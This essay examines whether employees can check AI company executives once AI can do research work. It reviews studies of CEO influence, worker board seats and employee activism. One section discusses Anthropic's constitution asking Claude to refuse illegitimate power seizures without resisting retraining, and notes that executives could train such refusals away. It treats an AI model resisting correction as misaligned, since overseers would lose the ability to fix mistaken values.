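Economists disagree about how easily computing power could replace researchers. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied data from four AI companies in 2025 and found that the answer depended on how they modelled research. In one model, the two could easily replace each other. In another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, adding more of one was of little use without more of the other. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, later warned that the debate rested on shakier data and assumptions than most people realised, and recommended running experiments.

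If output depended equally on labour and computing power, in proportion to the square root of each, an 18% loss of research labour would reduce output by about 9%, and the setback over three months would shrink from 16 days to about 8. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company is short of people or of chips, but its executives probably can, which would give them an advantage in any negotiation.

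### Staff as a check on executives

An executive who wants something seriously wrong done has always needed the help of people who may refuse. At OpenAI, employees' threats to quit helped end the plan to start a bidding war among world powers. Once AI can do the work, executives could carry out such a plan without asking anyone who might object. This would remove a safeguard that works even when nobody strikes, because executives tend not to propose what they expect their staff to refuse.

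Some companies are already using their staff to train possible replacements. In May, Meta employees began a petition against a programme that collects their keystrokes, mouse movements and other computer-use data to train AI models. More than 1,600 had signed by June (Bansal, 2026, *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*).

The main reply is that companies can train models to refuse improper orders too. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. In it, the company asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic makes the request. Claude may decline openly, like a conscientious objector, but should not deceive people, sabotage the work or resist being retrained.

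A model that reliably refused would in some ways be a better safeguard than a workforce. When some employees refuse, an executive can look for another who is willing, but every copy of the model would refuse. Employees may also comply for fear of losing a visa or unvested stock, which a model doesn't have.

The same uniformity is dangerous if the training is unreliable. If each of 100 employees independently has a 5% chance of refusing an improper order, the chance that at least one refuses is 99.4%. If 100 copies of a model share one disposition, and there is a 5% chance that it leads them to refuse, the chance that at least one refuses is still 5%.

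Executives can also change the model. Anthropic writes the constitution and may revise it, and because Claude is not supposed to resist retraining, the company could train away a refusal it disliked. That rule makes sense for safety, because a model with mistaken values should not be able to block its own correction. But an engineer who refuses an order can quit, and the company cannot train away her objection. The constitution covers only Claude's general-access models, so a specialised model built for internal use might follow different rules.

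None of this would help with an ordinary strike. Claude would probably do the work of striking researchers if asked, because doing so is not a seizure of power.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that organised staff could demand more openness about how fast AI is improving itself, and that they may never have this much leverage again. They could also ask for outside evaluators to test whether the models executives use internally refuse improper orders, and for notice before anyone changes the rules those models follow. Executives will find these requests easier to turn down once the models can train their successors without help.

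## What research on other companies finds about executives and workers

A guess about how Anthropic would have acted under another chief executive, or how Google would have acted without a petition, is based on one company and one dispute. Economists and sociologists have studied similar questions across hundreds or thousands of ordinary companies, so they can compare firms that had a certain kind of leader, or gave workers a certain kind of power, with similar firms that did not.

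### Following managers from firm to firm

A company may buy many competitors because its chief executive likes acquisitions, or because every firm in its industry is doing the same. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tried to separate these explanations by following executives who changed employers. If a manager's first company made more acquisitions than its finances would predict, and her second company started doing so after she arrived, she probably contributed to the change.

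Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar searched records of large American companies from 1969 to 1999 and found slightly over 500 executives who had spent at least three years at each of two firms. For each corporate policy, they built a statistical model that accounted for the year, lasting differences between firms and changes in each firm's finances. Then they added a term for each manager and measured how much more of the variation in the policy the model explained.

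The managers added a little over 4 percentage points on average, including 2 for debt, 5 for research spending and 11 for acquisitions. Individual managers could still differ widely. Firms in the sample made about 0.7 acquisitions a year. A manager in the bottom quarter lowered that by about 0.5, while one in the top quarter raised it by about 0.4. Much of the effect on acquisitions came from executives below the chief executive, especially heads of divisions and chief operating officers.

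Bertrand and Schoar did not claim to have shown that managers caused these differences, because boards do not hire at random. A board that has already decided to expand may look for someone known for buying companies. They found that policies changed after the new manager arrived and not in the three years before, but this could also happen if a board waited for the right person to carry out its plan.

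### When a chief executive dies

*Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) avoided this problem by studying departures that the board had not chosen. An earlier version, *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), covered 8,615 firms and looked at departures due to death, health problems and, in some of the analysis, ordinary retirement. Investment, debt and profitability did not change abnormally afterwards. In the published version, company policies varied no more than usual after such departures, but changed more than usual after departures that the firm had some say in. Those changes were larger when the board probably had more candidates to choose from. The directors who wanted a change and picked someone to make it may therefore be partly responsible for a new chief executive's policies.

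They also tested Bertrand and Schoar's method on scrambled data, assigning each chief executive who had changed firms to a random firm the executive had never joined. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the method still found highly significant personal styles. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial “style”*, tried to replicate Bertrand and Schoar's study, got weaker effects, and found that randomised careers generally produced results as strong as real ones.

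*Faulty Logic?* (2023), a blog post by an econometrician at SMU, argues that the scrambling test proves much less than it appears to. The post describes a simulation of 100 firms whose chief executives mattered. Scrambling the executives' moves still produced highly significant results, so a significant result from scrambled data cannot show that leaders are unimportant.

The blog's own numbers don't refute all of the criticism, though. In the simulation, the test statistic was 162 with the correct data and about 50 with the scrambled data. In Fee, Hadlock and Pierce's real data, the scrambled version sometimes scored higher than the correct one, which would be surprising if executives carried strong styles from job to job. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, also tracked managers who moved between firms and found that managers help to explain how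 exposed a firm is to risk, but the same doubts may apply.

An executive could matter a great deal at one company without having a style that transfers to the next. In the working paper *Good and Bad CEOs* (2023, revised May 2026), Jenter, Matveyev and Roth identified 449 deaths of chief executives at American public companies between 1980 and 2012. Of these, 152 were sudden, from causes such as car accidents. A sudden death is about as close as research can get to the counterfactual test, since the firm keeps its staff and rivals but gets a different leader.

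The average share price fell by only 1.7% on the day a company announced a leader's sudden death. But over the four days surrounding the announcement, a tenth of the companies lost at least 13% of their value and another tenth gained at least 11%. The average can hide how much individual leaders mattered because gains and losses cancel out. Shareholders' judgements were also fairly accurate. Over the next three years, companies with share price reactions in the worst third failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar firms, and those in the best third failed 5.7 points less often.

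Jenter and colleagues agree with Fee, Hadlock and Pierce that average performance doesn't change, but they found that after sudden deaths, performance improved a lot at some firms and worsened a lot at others. They didn't find this spread when the death followed an illness, perhaps because the firm had time to prepare. The earlier study combined the two kinds of death, which may explain part of the disagreement.

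Founders had larger effects, both good and bad. Share prices fell by an average of 5.9% after the sudden death of a founder under 59 and rose by an average of 7.0% after the sudden death of one over 65. Jenter and colleagues suggest that founders have more control or are harder to remove, which magnifies the effects of both good and bad leadership. This is relevant to AI because Amodei, Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg all helped to found the companies they run. Company size makes the comparison harder, because chief executives seemed to matter most at small and newly listed firms, and Anthropic is newly listed but very large.

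All these studies measure financial outcomes. A chief executive who refuses a military contract might barely change a company's debt, dividends or share price, so the research could miss the kind of influence that matters here. *Managerial Style and Attention*, by Dessein and Santos, gives a theoretical reason to expect more of this influence at AI companies. In its model, managers have limited attention and must choose what to focus on. In a complex environment, small differences in expertise lead them to focus on different things, and their firms end up behaving very differently. A frontier laboratory is surely a complex environment, but nobody seems to have tested the model on one.

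### What happened when workers got board seats

German companies have two boards. The executive board runs the business, and the supervisory board appoints, pays and can dismiss the executives. Until 1994, stock corporations generally had to give at least a third of the supervisory seats to representatives elected by the workforce. A reform that year exempted stock corporations that were formed after August 10 and had 500 or fewer employees. Older corporations had to keep their worker representatives.

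A company formed in July 1994 was probably much like one formed that September, but only the first had to have worker directors. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, compared stock corporations formed in the two years before the reform with those formed in the two years after. They checked that owners had not timed their paperwork to avoid the rule.

Older firms might pay differently because of their age, so the economists also looked at limited liability companies formed on the same dates, whose rules had not changed. Suppose the older stock corporations paid 3% more than the younger ones, and the older limited liability companies paid 2% more than the younger ones. Only the remaining 1 percentage point would count as an effect of worker directors.

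Estimates of how much worker directors raise wages ranged from 0.4% to 2.3%, too small to distinguish from zero, and the main comparison ruled out an effect above 4%. American unions, by contrast, are usually associated with wages 10% to 20% higher. Firms with worker directors had slightly more capital, if anything, although critics had predicted that investors would put less money into firms where workers shared control.

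Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, review similar evidence from other countries. In 1991, Finland gave workers at firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation. Wages rose slightly, and productivity rose somewhat more. A recent study of large French firms, which had to add worker directors from 2015, found similar effects, although French labour relations are more hostile.

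Researchers offer three explanations for the small effects of putting workers on boards. Worker directors are nearly always a minority, many European workplaces already consult their staff informally, and other institutions, such as industry-wide bargaining, already deal with many of the problems. The first explanation would also apply to an AI company. If staff elected two of seven directors, the other five could always outvote them, and at Alphabet the founders would still control the shareholder vote. The other two apply less well in the United States, where staff have fewer formal rights, so a board seat might add more there than it did in Germany.

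A board seat might be most useful for the information it gives worker representatives. German worker directors have the same right to information as the rest of the supervisory board. A staff-elected director at Google could have asked about the classified Pentagon contract before the company signed it, though confidentiality rules might have prevented the director from telling colleagues.

This research has two gaps that matter for AI. First, it measures pay, investment and productivity, so it provides almost no evidence on whether worker directors change what a company makes or whom it sells to. Second, most of the German firms had fewer than 500 employees, and those employees presumably lived mainly on their wages. AI researchers with several million dollars in stock might instead elect directors who want what the other shareholders want.

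### How employee groups won partner benefits

In 1990, no major American corporation provided health insurance for the partners of its lesbian and gay employees, but by early 2004, more than 200 of the Fortune 500 did. *Working It Out*, a study of Fortune 1000 companies, found that most of those that adopted the policy did so only after pressure from groups of lesbian, gay and bisexual employees. These groups had no authority, so this is some of the best large-scale evidence that staff without authority can change company policy. But as the benefits became common, some firms would have copied their competitors even without this pressure.

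*The Nixon-in-China Effect* (2008), by Forrest Briscoe and Sean Safford, argued that companies paid more attention when a firm known for resisting activists adopted domestic-partner benefits than when a firm known for accommodating them did. The title refers to Richard Nixon, whose anti-communist record made his visit to China harder to dismiss. By the same logic, Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms may have had little influence on its competitors because everyone expected Anthropic to have limits. A refusal by Google might have persuaded more of them.

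Outside campaigners also helped change company policies. Ghosh (2021) followed 456 Fortune 500 companies from 2008 to 2017, after campaigners made health benefits for gender transition a condition of keeping a good score in a public rating of employers. The affected companies were among the most likely to add the benefits. Pressure from the wider workplace movement explained most of the early adoptions, while employee activism and imitation explained the later ones.

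Health benefits are part of employees' pay and conditions, whereas public statements are closer to a policy choice. *Why Do Corporations Engage in LGBT Rights Activism?* (Maks-Solomon and Drewry, 2020) examined the statements that the 500 largest listed American companies made in support of LGBT rights between 2011 and 2017. Companies with LGBT employee groups were more likely to speak out, but the pattern held for highly educated workforces, like those at AI companies. The study was observational, and a company with sympathetic executives may be more likely both to have such a group and to make such statements.

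A public statement requires little of a company, and insurance for partners was a modest expense that helped with recruitment. These victories are therefore more like OpenAI's decision to release former staff from its ban on criticism than like giving up a military contract.

The number of companies also matters. If 10 firms out of 500 refuse to insure employees' partners, staff at the other 490 still have the benefit. But the military gets a model for autonomous weapons if even one of six frontier laboratories agrees to supply it, so AI staff who want to prevent something must win at almost every company. Researchers also cannot run a meaningful regression on only six companies.

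### Studies of AI researchers and software engineers

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) surveys campaigns from 2013 to 2019 and attributes their success to a shared culture and to the scarcity of people with the right skills. Scarcity could bring quick results. In one of the paper's examples, from April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over its joint centre with an arms company. The university soon clarified that it would not work on autonomous weapons.

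Belfield opened by quoting Demis Hassabis, who said in 2019 that "researchers individually have a lot of power" because they were scarce. In 2025, Hassabis helped explain why Google was dropping its pledge not to build AI weapons.

Belfield also treated the government, managers and employees as three "veto players" in American military AI, meaning that all three had to agree before the status quo could change. The government and many managers wanted AI companies to do more military work, but a large group of employees did not. This model described Google reasonably well after Project Maven, but not in April 2026, when executives signed the classified contract over their staff's objections.

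He had listed several things that could weaken staff, including a larger supply of researchers and a bigger, less close-knit profession. The larger supply does not seem to have hurt the best-known researchers, whose pay has risen enormously since he wrote. It is more plausible that the bigger, looser profession has weakened staff, since a much smaller share of Google's workforce signed in 2026 than in 2018. Researchers who are hard to replace have leverage, but to turn it into a campaign they also need colleagues who agree and somewhere to find them.

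Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. If that is roughly right, only a small fraction of these resignations are public. But an employer that never learns why someone left has no reason to change its policy in response.

*The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2021) examines 25 collective actions in the American AI industry between 2010 and 2020. In this account, workers first identify a harm and managers decide what to do about it. Workers turn to collective action when they disagree with managers about whether something is harmful or how to deal with it. Andreas Kirsch similarly went public about DeepMind's ban on criticism only after a formal complaint. The study used only publicly reported actions,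 so it can show how protests start but not how often staff get their way in private.

David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 for *It's about Power* (2023). The engineers' concerns ranged from individual bugs to whether their industry should exist, and included military uses and surveillance. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns, partly because their jobs were insecure and partly because their employers' incentives worked against it. Most of the engineers did not work at frontier laboratories, where staff have scarcer skills and larger savings. But many researchers there also have a lot to lose by objecting, such as unvested stock or a visa.
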